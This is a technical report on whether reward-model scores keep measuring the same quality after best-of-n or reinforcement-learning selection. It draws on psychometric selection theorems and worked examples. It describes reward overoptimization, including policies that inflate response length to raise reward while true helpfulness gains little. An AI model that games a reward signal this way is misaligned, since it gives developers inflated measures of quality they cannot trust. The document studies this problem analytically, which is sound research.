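# Does a reward model still measure the same construct after heavy selection?

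## Reward models, constructs and selection

A reward model is trained to evaluate AI output. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which developers of language models use in place of human judgements because they could never collect one for every response. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can often do without a reward model. No program can check helpfulness or tone in this way, so a model trained on people's preferences scores them instead. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of reward models throughout the later stages of training, from filtering data to supplying the signal for reinforcement learning.

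A reward model's score is similar to a test score that stands in for an ability nobody can observe directly. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental attributes, have worked on such test scores for more than a century. They have theorems about what happens to a test's meaning after a university or employer has used it to select people, and statistical checks for whether the test still measures the same thing. Developers also use reward models for selection, and in some experiments they keep only one response in a thousand. Whether the psychometric theory applies to reward models is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some terms from both fields.

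### From comparisons to a score

The training data are pairs. For a given prompt x, an annotator (a person, or nowadays often another language model) looks at two responses and marks one as better. To turn such pairs into a score, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ as

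P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Developers take a language model, give it a single numerical output, and adjust its weights to make the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) as small as possible over all the pairs. A pair in the right order with a wide margin adds almost nothing to this sum. A pair in the wrong order adds roughly the size of the error.

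Adding to r any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons fix a reward only up to a shift for each prompt. So if one response scores 4 on its prompt and another scores 3 on a different prompt, the scores don't show that the first response is better.

Social scientists use the same formula for measurement. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) applies it to texts, such as adverts that differ in how negative they are, and treats each text's fitted strength as its position on a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that observed scores are supposed to reflect. A reward can likewise be read as an estimate of where a response lies on a scale of quality, but fitting produces whatever scale best predicts the annotators' choices, which may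 not be quality.

### Two ways of selecting on the score

The reference policy is the language model before optimization. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever produces the actions, which here are the responses. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models this way with n = 16, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to n = 60,000.

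How far does this move the output away from what the reference policy would have produced? The usual measure is the KL divergence: take a response from the optimized policy, compute the logarithm of how much more probable it is there than under the reference policy, and average over responses. It is zero when the two policies are the same. For best-of-n the standard expression is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

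which gives 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm) at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Sampling sixty times as much only about triples the distance.

The expression, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be derived from ranks. Let u be a response's percentile among the reference policy's scores, from 0 to 1. For an ordinary response u is uniform, and for the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence between those two distributions is log n plus (n − 1) times the winner's average log u, which is −1/n. This derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general the expression is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The bound is close for long responses, where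 the same text rarely comes up twice, but it can be far off for one-word answers.

The second way is reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. Developers train the policy π to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ reference policy)

where β is the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The ideal end point is the reference policy's own responses, reweighted by reward. This is a softer form of best-of-n selection, which is why a theory of selection might apply to training. The reweighting can still be steep, however. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 when they trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At that value, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, though a run with a limited number of steps may not come near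 this optimum.

Here the policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still lead to different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

"Optimization pressure" describes how strongly selection or training favors outputs with high reward. People measure it by the number of samples (n), by KL divergence from the initial policy, or by the increase in reward. These measures are hard to convert into one another. For example, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

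### Helpfulness and length

A score's construct is the attribute it is meant to measure. For example, a reward model whose construct is helpfulness might give higher scores to more helpful responses, but also to the longer of two equally helpful responses.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three preference datasets and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between reward and response length. They used one of these datasets, which had human labels for question answering, to train a policy with PPO. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and when they compared only responses of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also trained a policy with a simple length formula in place of the reward model. Simulated annotators preferred its responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for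 the policy trained on the learned reward. This comparison is weaker evidence than the 2% figure because, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the simulated annotators may themselves prefer longer responses.

Length inflation persists. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on a length-biased reward doubled a model's average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, although chat quality also improved. But the bias no longer always favours longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a wrong answer, a concise right answer, and a padded version of the right answer more than twice as long. Length affected the scores of all five. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference,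 penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. The example here uses the older bias, towards longer answers.

A small equation helps. Let H be a response's helpfulness and L its excess length, meaning length beyond what the question needs. (Length as such won't do, since a longer answer may well be more informative.) Put both on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, assume they are unrelated among the reference policy's responses, and let

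r = 0.6·H + 0.6·L + e

where e is random error with variance 0.28. These are made-up numbers, convenient because the variance of r comes to 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 1.

Reliability is the share of score variance due to true differences between the cases. In test theory, a difference is true if it would recur on a repeat measurement. Differences in excess length would recur, so they count toward the reliability of r, which is 0.72. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects its construct, and here helpfulness accounts for only 0.36 of the variance. A reward model can therefore be quite reliable and still be a mediocre measure of what its developers care about.

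Most reward models return the same score every time for the same text, so rescoring it is not an informative repeat measurement. An informative one would require, for example, training a second model on a fresh sample of comparisons or scoring trivial rewordings of the text. More comparisons from the same annotators would shrink e but leave the 0.6 on length unchanged. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of leaderboards that use language models as judges. If the judge is biased, extra data only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong estimate.

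Real reward models have more than one L. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type, and such features interact. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty during training, responses got shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither of the last two changes appeared without the penalty.

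### Responses as examinees

The translation between the two fields runs as follows.

| Testing | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Examinee | A response |
| Ability | The quality of the response |
| Item | The reward model, or one line of a rubric |
| Setting of the test | The prompt |
| Parent population | The reference policy's responses |
| Selection variable | The reward that the developers optimize |
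| Selected group | Best-of-n winners, or the trained policy's responses |

Preference comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores for each prompt, so scores from different prompts have no common zero. Groups of responses should therefore be compared within a prompt.

The row for items is hard to apply in practice, because many psychometric checks compare items with each other. A school test has dozens of items, but a reward model gives only one number. Rubrics can help. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes the growing practice of scoring a response against a list of fine-grained criteria, each of which can serve as an item. Scores from several different reward models for the same response could also serve as items. Gehrmann mainly argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job, although they have different names and their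 literatures seldom cite each other. If that's right, evidence about AI judges is also relevant to reward models.

Katoch and colleagues apply the psychometric terms differently, treating the language model as the examinee, the prompt as the item and the judge as a rater that may be strict or lenient. That suits a leaderboard, which compares models. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning select among responses, so for the question in this report the examinees have to be the responses.

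### How a proxy parts from its goal

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score, so the selected items are worse than they look. In the extremal kind, selection reaches cases where the score and the goal are related differently than in ordinary cases. In the causal kind, someone intervenes in a way that raises the score, or breaks its link with the goal, without improving the goal to match. In the adversarial kind, an agent with other goals exploits the selection on the score.

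Gao and colleagues applied the list to reward models, and they worked out the regressional case. They call the score under optimization the proxy reward and the score that counts as the truth the gold reward. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

points of gold reward. This is the reliability ratio of test theory. At a ratio of 0.7, a response two points above average on the proxy is on average 1.4 points above on the gold reward. That's disappointing but harmless, because the ratio is always positive and harder selection never makes things worse. When gold reward falls while proxy reward still rises, which is overoptimization, some other effect must be at work, or else noise of a less well-behaved sort.

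The same holds for the equation with H and L if H, L and the error are all normally distributed. A response whose reward is two standard deviations above average is, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above average in both helpfulness and excess length, so it is typically padded but still more helpful than most. The bias does real damage only if padding starts to make responses less helpful somewhere beyond the range that the annotators saw. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate this extremal case, and they expect extremal effects to cause most of the decline in their own experiments.

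The question about reward models therefore has two parts, and the first is whether the score keeps its meaning under selection. If a response typical of best-of-1,000 winners tends to score higher than an equally helpful response typical of the reference policy, then the same score represents different levels of helpfulness in the two groups. Psychometricians call this a lack of measurement invariance.

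The other part is whether anyone can use theory to predict the value of n or KL at which the score fails, using only data on the reference policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of audit responses can distinguish a reward model whose bias is gone from one whose bias has moved to another feature, even when the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the set. Their theorem concerns repairs to reward models, not forecasts, but a forecast also needs assumptions to extrapolate from responses that someone has examined to responses that will appear only under selection.

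## What the selection theorems prove

Suppose that every applicant to a university sits an entrance exam of four papers, in algebra, geometry, statistics and mechanics. An applicant's score on each paper is

x = 50 + 8z + u

where z is mathematical ability, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In factor analysis z is a common factor, because it affects all four papers. The intercept is 50 and the loading is 8. The unique factor u covers luck on the day and any knowledge that only one of the papers calls for. Let u have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 6, and let it be unrelated to ability and to the other papers' unique factors. A paper's variance is then 64 + 36 = 100, and any two papers correlate at 0.64. These numbers are invented, and everything in the example follows a normal distribution.

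The university then admits some of the applicants. Whether the equation still holds among those admitted depends on the quantity the university used to choose them.

### The Pearson–Lawley formulas

In the first example, a university ignores the exam and admits the top tenth of applicants by school grades. We assume that grades correlate at 0.8 with ability and not at all with the unique factors.

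Karl Pearson worked out at the start of the twentieth century what such selection does to the means, variances and correlations of normally distributed variables. Aitken (1934), in *Note on Selection from a Multivariate Normal Population*, gave a compact derivation with matrices. Derrick Lawley restated the results in the 1940s, and psychometricians now call them the Pearson–Lawley formulas. Let v stand for one or more selection variables, with covariance matrix Σ_vv before selection and Σ\*_vv after it. Let x stand for the other variables, and let B hold the slopes from a linear regression of x on v. After selection,

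Σ\*_xv = B Σ\*_vv

Σ\*_xx = Σ_xx − B (Σ_vv − Σ\*_vv) B′

and the mean of x shifts by B times the shift in the mean of v.

We can see why by writing x = a + Bv + e, where e is the part of x that v doesn't predict. Selecting on v changes the distribution of v but not the slopes B or the covariance of e, so the only change in the covariance matrix of x is that BΣ\*_vvB′ replaces BΣ_vvB′.

Allen and Dunbar, in *Standard Errors of Correlations Adjusted for Incidental Selection*, state the two assumptions this argument needs. The relation between v and the other variables must be linear, and the variances and covariances of those variables must be the same at every value of v. Linearity would fail if an extra grade point went with five more exam marks among weak pupils but only one more among strong pupils. The second assumption would fail if pupils with top grades all got similar exam marks while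 pupils with middling grades got widely different marks.

Both assumptions hold in the example. The admitted tenth has a mean ability of 1.40 and averages 61.2 on every paper. The correlation between any two papers falls from 0.64 to 0.45. Psychometricians call this range restriction. The admitted students differ less in ability, so ability accounts for less of the difference between their scores. The regression of each paper on grades stays fixed, in both its slope and the scatter around it, but the regression of one paper on another changes. Ten extra marks in geometry go with 6.4 extra in algebra among applicants, but with only 4.5 among the admitted students. Allen and Dunbar point out that slopes between two indirectly selected variables can change in this way.

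Researchers also run the formulas backwards, to estimate a correlation among all applicants when they have scores only for the selected ones. If r denotes correlations in the selected group, and k is the variance of v before selection divided by its variance afterwards, minus 1, the corrected correlation between papers x and y is

(r_xy + k·r_xv·r_yv) / √[(1 + k·r_xv²)(1 + k·r_yv²)]

Applying this correction to the admitted tenth raises the correlation from 0.45 back to 0.64, but it also makes the estimate less precise. Allen and Dunbar simulated 54 conditions, all of which satisfied the two assumptions, with 250 samples in each. In one set of conditions, the true correlation was 0.25 and each selected sample had 100 cases. The corrected correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.09 when selection had kept 90% of the population, and 0.18 when it had kept 10%. So even when both assumptions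 hold exactly, heavy selection makes it difficult to recover the parent population's correlation.

### Whether factors survive selection

Selection mattered to psychologists of the 1930s and 1940s because they inferred abilities from the correlations between tests, and selection changes correlations. Suppose mathematical and verbal ability correlate at 0.5 among a university's applicants. If the university could admit the top tenth by the sum of the two abilities, they would correlate at −0.33 among its students, because anyone weak in one has to be strong in the other to get in. A psychologist who tested only the students would wrongly conclude that applicants who are better at one tend to be worse at the other.

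Godfrey Thomson doubted that the factors found by factor analysis were basic psychological processes. His reasons, as Thurstone (1945) gives them in *The Effects of Selection in Factor Analysis*, were that selection helps determine how strongly the factors correlate, and that selection on several variables can add "incidental" factors. Thurstone was less pessimistic. He held that selection changes the correlations between mathematical and verbal ability without changing what either ability is, and that incidental factors belong with the residue of particular experiments.

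Meredith (1964), in *Notes on factorial invariance*, later supported Thurstone's view within limits by applying Lawley's theorem to a population in which the factor model holds. Meredith found that the same factor pattern, the table of loadings with one row for each test and one column for each factor, describes every subpopulation that selection can produce. The result assumes that selection does not act directly on the observed variables and does not reduce the rank of the system.

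Admission by school grades satisfies both conditions, so the loading is 8 among the students, as it was among the applicants. Admission by the algebra mark would violate the condition on observed variables. The rank condition requires the factors to keep varying separately after selection. If the university admitted only people of exactly the same ability, z would have no variance, and the students' scores would carry no information about the loading. With two abilities, the rank would also fall if every admitted student's verbal ability were an exact function of their mathematical ability.

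The invariant pattern is not unique. An analyst can replace "mathematical" and "verbal" ability with their sum and difference, adjust the loadings to match, and fit the data equally well in every group. Meredith's result therefore guarantees that some common description exists, but choosing the one whose factors should be called abilities is a question for psychology.

### Measurement invariance

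*Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993), the published version of William Meredith's presidential address to the Psychometric Society in June 1993, begins with a definition of measurement invariance that doesn't depend on a linear model. In this definition, X is the set of observed scores, W is the latent variable they are meant to measure, and V is whatever selection is based on. V can have several parts, such as grades, age and school, some of which may be latent.

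A selection function s(v) gives the probability that a case with V = v enters the selected group. For the university that takes the top tenth by grades, s(v) is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. If a university admitted 80% of applicants with high grades and 10% of the rest, s(v) would be 0.8 for high grades and 0.1 for all others.

Measurement invariance for a given V means that

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

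at every combination of x, w and v in the sample space, that is, every combination that can occur in the parent population. F is the distribution function. In the exam, two applicants of equal ability must have the same chance of each possible score, whatever their school grades. Meredith took this definition from Mellenbergh's work of 1989.

Theorem 1 shows that the definition amounts to local independence, that is, X and V are independent once W is fixed. The proof uses only the rule for splitting up a joint density:

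f(x, w, v) = f(x | w, v) · f(v | w) · f(w)

If invariance holds, f(x | w, v) = f(x | w). The joint density is then f(x | w) · f(v | w) · f(w), so X and V are independent given w. Conversely, if X and V are independent given w, learning v does not change the distribution of x at that w, so invariance holds.

V and X are normally correlated across all applicants, since able people get good grades and exam scores, but the condition concerns only applicants of the same ability. Suppose some schools drill their pupils in timed questions, which raises both their grades and their exam scores without making them better at mathematics. Among applicants of equal ability, those with higher grades would then tend to have higher exam scores, and invariance would fail. If the university could select on ability itself, invariance would hold, because V would add no information to W.

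By Theorem 2, if X is measurement invariant with respect to V, no selection function on V can disturb the relation between X and W. To prove it, take the density after selection, which is

s(v) · f(x, w, v) / ∫ s(v) f(v) dv

Under invariance this equals f(x | w) multiplied by a term that involves only w and v. The factor s(v) is part of that term, so selection of any severity or shape leaves f(x | w) unchanged. Whether the university admits the top tenth by grades, the top thousandth, or a mixture of the best and the worst, admitted students of a given ability will have the same score distribution as applicants of that ability.

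Agreement between groups establishes invariance only with respect to the variable that defines the groups. If V takes a few distinct values, and the groups at each value all have the same distribution of X given W, then Theorem 3 establishes invariance with respect to that V. For example, an exam that treats men and women of equal ability alike is invariant with respect to sex, but Meredith warns that invariance need not hold once the examiner also divides them by age. A comparison of a few broad groups can easily miss a difference that more specific selection would expose.

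### Weak, strong and strict invariance

Full measurement invariance concerns whole distributions, but Meredith also defined a weaker version that concerns only means and covariances. X is weakly measurement invariant if its expected value and covariance matrix, given w and v, both depend only on w.

The requirement on variances matters because unequal variances can make selection unfair even when expected scores are equal. Suppose two groups of applicants have average ability, and everyone in them can expect 50 marks on a paper with a pass mark of 62. In one group, scores have a standard deviation of 6 around that expectation, so 2.3% pass. In the other, the standard deviation is 9 and 9.1% pass, which makes its members about four times as likely to get through.

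The result for weak invariance is similar to Theorem 2. If weak invariance holds in the parent population, the mean and covariance of X given W are the same after any selection on V. The word "weak" has since acquired another use. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) attributes to Meredith and Teresi (2006) a scale on which weak invariance requires the groups to share regression slopes but does not restrict intercepts or noise.

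To test any of this, researchers need a model, because they can't observe W. Meredith used the factor model, which for several tests and factors is

x = α + Λz + u

with intercepts α, loadings Λ, common factors z and unique factors u. In a selected group s, let ξ_s and Φ_s be the mean and covariance matrix of the common factors. Strong factorial invariance holds if every group that selection on V can produce satisfies

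μ_s = α + Λξ_s

Σ_s = ΛΦ_sΛ′ + Ψ_s

where μ_s and Σ_s are the mean and covariance matrix of the observed scores, and Ψ_s is a diagonal matrix of unique variances. The equation for the means requires every difference in average score between groups to come from a difference in the common factors. If the admitted students average 61.2 in geometry, their mean ability must be 1.40, since 50 + 8 × 1.40 = 61.2. Strict factorial invariance adds that the unique variances are the same in every group:

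Σ_s = ΛΦ_sΛ′ + Ψ

The paper's opening example, the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests, violates the equation for the means. A model in which all sex differences had to come through the common factors, with equal unique variances, fitted poorly (p = 0.002). On some tests, such as general information and card rotation, men and women with the same common factor scores had different average test scores. Meredith attributed the gap in general information to the men's longer education. When he pooled the sexes, a model with four factors fitted better than one with three, and the fourth factor was "essentially uninterpretable unless one knows that it represents sex differences". Pooling two groups that differ in this way can produce a factor that corresponds to no ability, similar to Thomson's incidental factors.

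When can selection on V be counted on to give strong invariance? Corollary 10 in Meredith's paper states the conditions, for a population in which the factor model holds. At every value of v:

1. the expected value of u is zero;
2. the covariances between z and u are zero;
3. the unique factors are uncorrelated with each other.

Let V in the exam consist of an applicant's grades and school. The condition on expected values would fail if only some schools taught statistics. Their pupils might score 5 marks more on the statistics paper than equally able pupils from other schools. A university that recruited from those schools would then see higher statistics marks that didn't reflect higher mathematical ability.

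The condition on z and u would fail if some schools taught statistics only to their most able pupils. Within such a school, ability and the unique factor of the statistics paper would rise together. The paper would then separate strong from weak pupils more sharply in that school than in the whole population, even if its pupils did no better on the paper, on average, than their ability predicts.

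Unique factors that are uncorrelated in the whole population can be correlated in a selected group. Suppose one school has the same teacher for algebra and geometry, so pupils who get on with that teacher do better on both papers than their mathematical ability predicts. Another school lets pupils specialize in one subject, so those who do better than predicted on algebra tend to do worse than predicted on geometry. The two effects may cancel over all applicants, in which case a factor analysis of the whole population wouldn't detect them. But a university that recruited from only one of the schools would find a relation between algebra and geometry scores that mathematical ability doesn't explain.

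Strict invariance also requires the unique variances to be the same at every v. This condition would fail if pupils from one school scored more erratically on the exam than other pupils, perhaps because they had never sat a timed paper. Meredith argued that practical users of tests need this stricter condition. When unique variances differ, the groups may differ in some specific knowledge, or the test may work differently in them, and we cannot tell from the factor model which explanation is right.

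Factorial invariance and measurement invariance are close but not identical. Meredith argued on grounds of plausibility that weak measurement invariance "almost certainly" holds when strict factorial invariance does, since any differences in specific knowledge and in measurement error would have to cancel exactly for the unique variances to be equal. *Weak measurement invariance with respect to unmeasured variables* extends the result to unmeasured potential sources of bias if they are statistically related to V or to the factor.

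Measurement invariance can also hold while loadings change. Suppose that geometry marks follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply around average ability and levelling off near the top of the mark range, and that applicants of equal ability have the same distribution of marks in every group. The test is then perfectly invariant, but a straight line fitted to the top tenth by ability will be much flatter than one fitted to all applicants, so the estimated loading will be lower. Meredith used S-shaped curves like this to construct a case in which groups selected from the high end and the middle of the ability range have different loadings. Nesselroade and Thompson (1995), in *Selection and Related Threats to Group Comparisons*, examined this kind of comparison, between the factor structures of higher- and lower-ability groups of adult twins. A changed loading may therefore mean that the test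 has come to measure something else, or that it is the same test in a range where it discriminates poorly.

### Selection on the test itself

So far the university has chosen its students by something other than the exam. Most universities that set an exam use it.

Meredith proves in Theorem 10 that if X is strongly factorially invariant with respect to selection on V, then the unique factors u are uncorrelated with V. Strong invariance requires the expected value of u to be zero at every value v of V, so the average of v times u is also zero. Meredith notes that strong or strict invariance therefore cannot hold when the selection variable is a function of X. Selecting on a score also selects on the score's own unique factor, so that factor's mean is no longer zero among the people selected, as with the error in regressional Goodhart.

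Algebra marks and school grades both have a correlation of 0.8 with ability, so admitting the top tenth by either measure produces students of the same average ability.

| Group | Mean ability | Mark expected at that ability | Mean mark in algebra | Mean mark on each other paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Top tenth by school grades | 1.40 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
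| Top tenth by algebra mark | 1.40 | 61.2 | 67.5 | 61.2 |
| Top tenth by exam total | 1.64 | 63.1 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

When the university selects by algebra, the other three papers behave just as they did under selection by grades. Only the algebra marks are too high, by 6.3 marks, which is the mean of the algebra paper's unique factor among the admitted students. Selection has not changed the algebra paper, the applicants or their marks, but the algebra marks relate differently to ability among those admitted.

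The size of the distortion depends on ability. The cut-off is 62.8 marks. Applicants of average ability score 50 in algebra on average, but the few who get in average 65, because they needed a lot of luck to pass the cut-off. Applicants two standard deviations above average in ability score 66 on average, and those who get in average 69. Selecting on the score therefore inflates it by an average of 15 marks for admitted applicants of average ability and 3 marks for the stronger ones.

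Meredith's remark has a small gap as a proof. When distributions are symmetrical, the squared distance of a score from its mean is a function of X but is uncorrelated with the unique factors, so Theorem 10 alone does not rule out selection on that distance. Such selection would still violate the condition in Corollary 10 on the covariances between z and u. Theorem 10 is enough for the usual rule of admitting the people with the highest marks. Theorem 1 leads to the same conclusion without a factor model, because measurement invariance requires X and V to be independent given w. If V is the score itself, the score must be independent of itself among people of equal ability, which is possible only if they all get the same score, with no noise.

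Selecting candidates by their total score on all four exam papers also lowers the correlations between the papers. Bengt Muthén's *Factor Structure in Groups Selected on Observed Scores* (1989) examines groups selected this way. By the Pearson–Lawley formulas, the correlation between any two exam papers falls from 0.64 in the population to 0.085 among the top tenth by total and −0.06 among the top hundredth. A psychologist who saw only the top hundredth would find no common ability behind the four papers, although ability accounts for 64% of the variance in each paper's scores in the population.

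In the top tenth by total, the means, variances and correlations fit the strict invariance equations perfectly, with the original intercept of 50, loading of 8 and unique variance of 36. But the fit puts the students' mean ability at 1.87, when it is really 1.64. Luck has raised scores on all four papers by the same amount, so in the data it looks just like extra ability. The fit is exact only because the four papers in this example measure ability equally well, so their simple total weights them just as the best estimate of ability would. Selection by algebra alone leaves a visible gap between algebra and the other papers. Statistical tests of invariance compare these same means and covariances, yet a selected group can satisfy the equations when the factor in them is no longer ability alone. A measure that played no part in the selection, such as a fifth paper marked later, would reveal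 the problem, because the students would average 63.1 on it instead of 65.0.

### Cases outside the parent population

All of these theorems start from a parent population and remove cases from it, so selection can make a kind of applicant more or less common but can't create a new kind. Meredith's definitions apply to every combination of x, w and v "in the sample space". After selection, they apply to the induced sample space, which contains only the combinations that s(v) has not excluded.

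Selection can make a rare kind of applicant more common only up to a limit. Since s(v) is a probability and can't exceed 1, the selected density is at most the original density divided by the share of applicants admitted. A university that admits one applicant in ten can raise the frequency of any kind of applicant at most tenfold. If one applicant in a million has low ability and near-perfect marks, at most one admitted student in 100,000 does.

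Now suppose someone steals the exam papers and sells the answers. More applicants now have low ability and full marks in all four papers than the original population ever contained. No function s(v) applied to earlier applicants could have produced this group, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it, even if the exam satisfied local independence before the theft. The exam might by luck still work for the new applicants, but the examiners would need new evidence to know.

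The same problem arises when researchers give a test to a different kind of test-taker. *Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with human tests, discusses a personality test designed for adults in English-speaking countries and later given to language models. It uses Meredith's definition and treats invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between the two populations. Language models are not a subset of those adults, so a theorem about selecting among adults cannot establish that invariance.

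Even inside the parent population, the guarantee requires local independence at every combination that can occur, including combinations so rare that a sample of a thousand applicants would probably contain none of them. If local independence fails for only one applicant in 100,000, an examiner who checks the exam on ordinary applicants will probably miss the failure. A university that selects hard enough in a direction that favors these exceptions may then fill its places with them.

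Meredith called the idea of a parent population for which measurement with X is appropriate "slippery at best", and added that researchers are often unsure what the selection variables are. A test can be invariant with respect to one selection variable V but not another. The four papers are strictly invariant under selection by school grades, but the algebra paper loses that property when the university selects by algebra marks.

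## What follows when the reward score does the selecting

A developer who keeps the response with the highest reward is selecting on the score itself, as the university did when it admitted students by their algebra marks. Meredith's remark after Theorem 10 rules out strong invariance in that case, but the size of the failure depends on the numbers, and it isn't obvious that a developer should be concerned.

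For a single prompt, let X be a response's reward, T its quality and E everything else in the reward, so that

X = T + E

Suppose quality T and error E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The reward X is scaled to have variance 1, with 0.6 of the variance due to quality and 0.4 due to error. If E were pure noise, 0.6 would be the reliability of the reward. We use that term here even though E may also contain a lasting bias, such as a bonus for length.

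### The best of sixteen responses

Suppose the developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, with a variance of about 0.30. At a reward of x, quality averages 0.6x and error averages 0.4x, so the winner's average reward of 1.77 consists of 1.06 of quality and 0.71 of error. Selecting directly on quality would gain an average of 1.37. Selecting on this reward therefore achieves 77% of the possible gain in quality, but the reward overstates the actual gain by two thirds.

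The Pearson–Lawley formulas, with the reward as v, supply the other changes.

| Quantity | Reference policy's responses | Best-of-16 winners |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0 | 1.77 |
| Mean quality | 0 | 1.06 |
| Mean error | 0 | 0.71 |
| Variance of quality | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Variance of error | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Covariance of quality and error | 0 | −0.17 |
| Slope of reward on quality | 1 | 0.51 |
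| Correlation of reward and quality | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The first condition in Meredith's Corollary 10 is that the unique factor should average zero at every value of the selection variable. The mean error of 0.71 violates this condition, since the unique factor here averages 0.4x.

The negative covariance violates the condition that the common and unique factors be uncorrelated at every value of the selection variable. Two responses with a reward of exactly 2 can differ in quality only if their errors differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. The covariance is −0.24 at any fixed reward and −0.17 among the winners, whose rewards still vary. The negative covariance also lowers the slope of reward on quality, which equals 1 + Cov(T, E)/Var(T). Better winners have lower error on average, so their rewards exceed those of worse winners by less than the difference in quality.

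Strict invariance requires the same unique variance in every selected group, so the fall in error variance from 0.40 to 0.29 violates it. Corollary 10 also requires unique factors to be uncorrelated with each other, but that condition doesn't apply here because a single reward has only one unique factor.

The fall in the correlation is harder to interpret, because range restriction alone would produce part of it. If the winners had the spread of quality shown in the table but the original, independent error, the correlation would be 0.68. The trade-off between quality and error accounts for the rest of the drop to 0.55. With best-of-1,000, the correlation would be about 0.4. A developer who found such a low correlation among heavily selected responses might conclude that the reward model had stopped working, although in this example it is working exactly as before.

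The slope of 0.51 is the average slope of a curve. The reference policy's responses of quality 0, 1 and 2 have average rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Among the winners, the averages are 1.29, 1.71 and 2.28. Selection inflates the rewards of mediocre responses most, as it did with the algebra marks of mediocre students.

### Quality at a given reward

Responses with a reward of 2 have an average quality of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.49, both among the reference policy's responses and among the best-of-16 winners.

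This agreement doesn't depend on normal distributions. Let f(t, x) be the joint density of quality and reward among the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Selection multiplies it by a weight w(x) that depends only on the reward. For best-of-n,

w(x) = n·F(x)^(n−1)

where F(x) is the share of the reference policy's responses that score below x. For the ideal KL-penalized policy, w(x) is exp(x/β) divided by a constant. To get the distribution of quality at a given reward, divide the joint density by its total over all values of t. The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

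Psychometricians would recognize this as Theorem 2 with quality and reward swapped. If you already know a response's reward, you learn nothing more about its quality from the fact that it was selected on that reward. The argument holds for any T, including factual accuracy, length, or the rating a particular person would give the text.

Measurement invariance therefore fails when n is greater than 1, because winning responses tend to have higher rewards than other responses of the same quality. Responses with the same reward still have the same expected quality whether or not they won, so prediction invariance holds at every n.

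Prediction invariance requires the weight to depend only on the reward. In the earlier equation with helpfulness H and excess length L, responses with a reward of 2 have an average helpfulness of 1.2. If the developer first discards every response that is longer or shorter than its question needs, L is 0 for all the remaining responses, and those with a reward of 2 have an average helpfulness of 1.88. The extra filter has changed the helpfulness that a reward of 2 predicts, in this case for the better.

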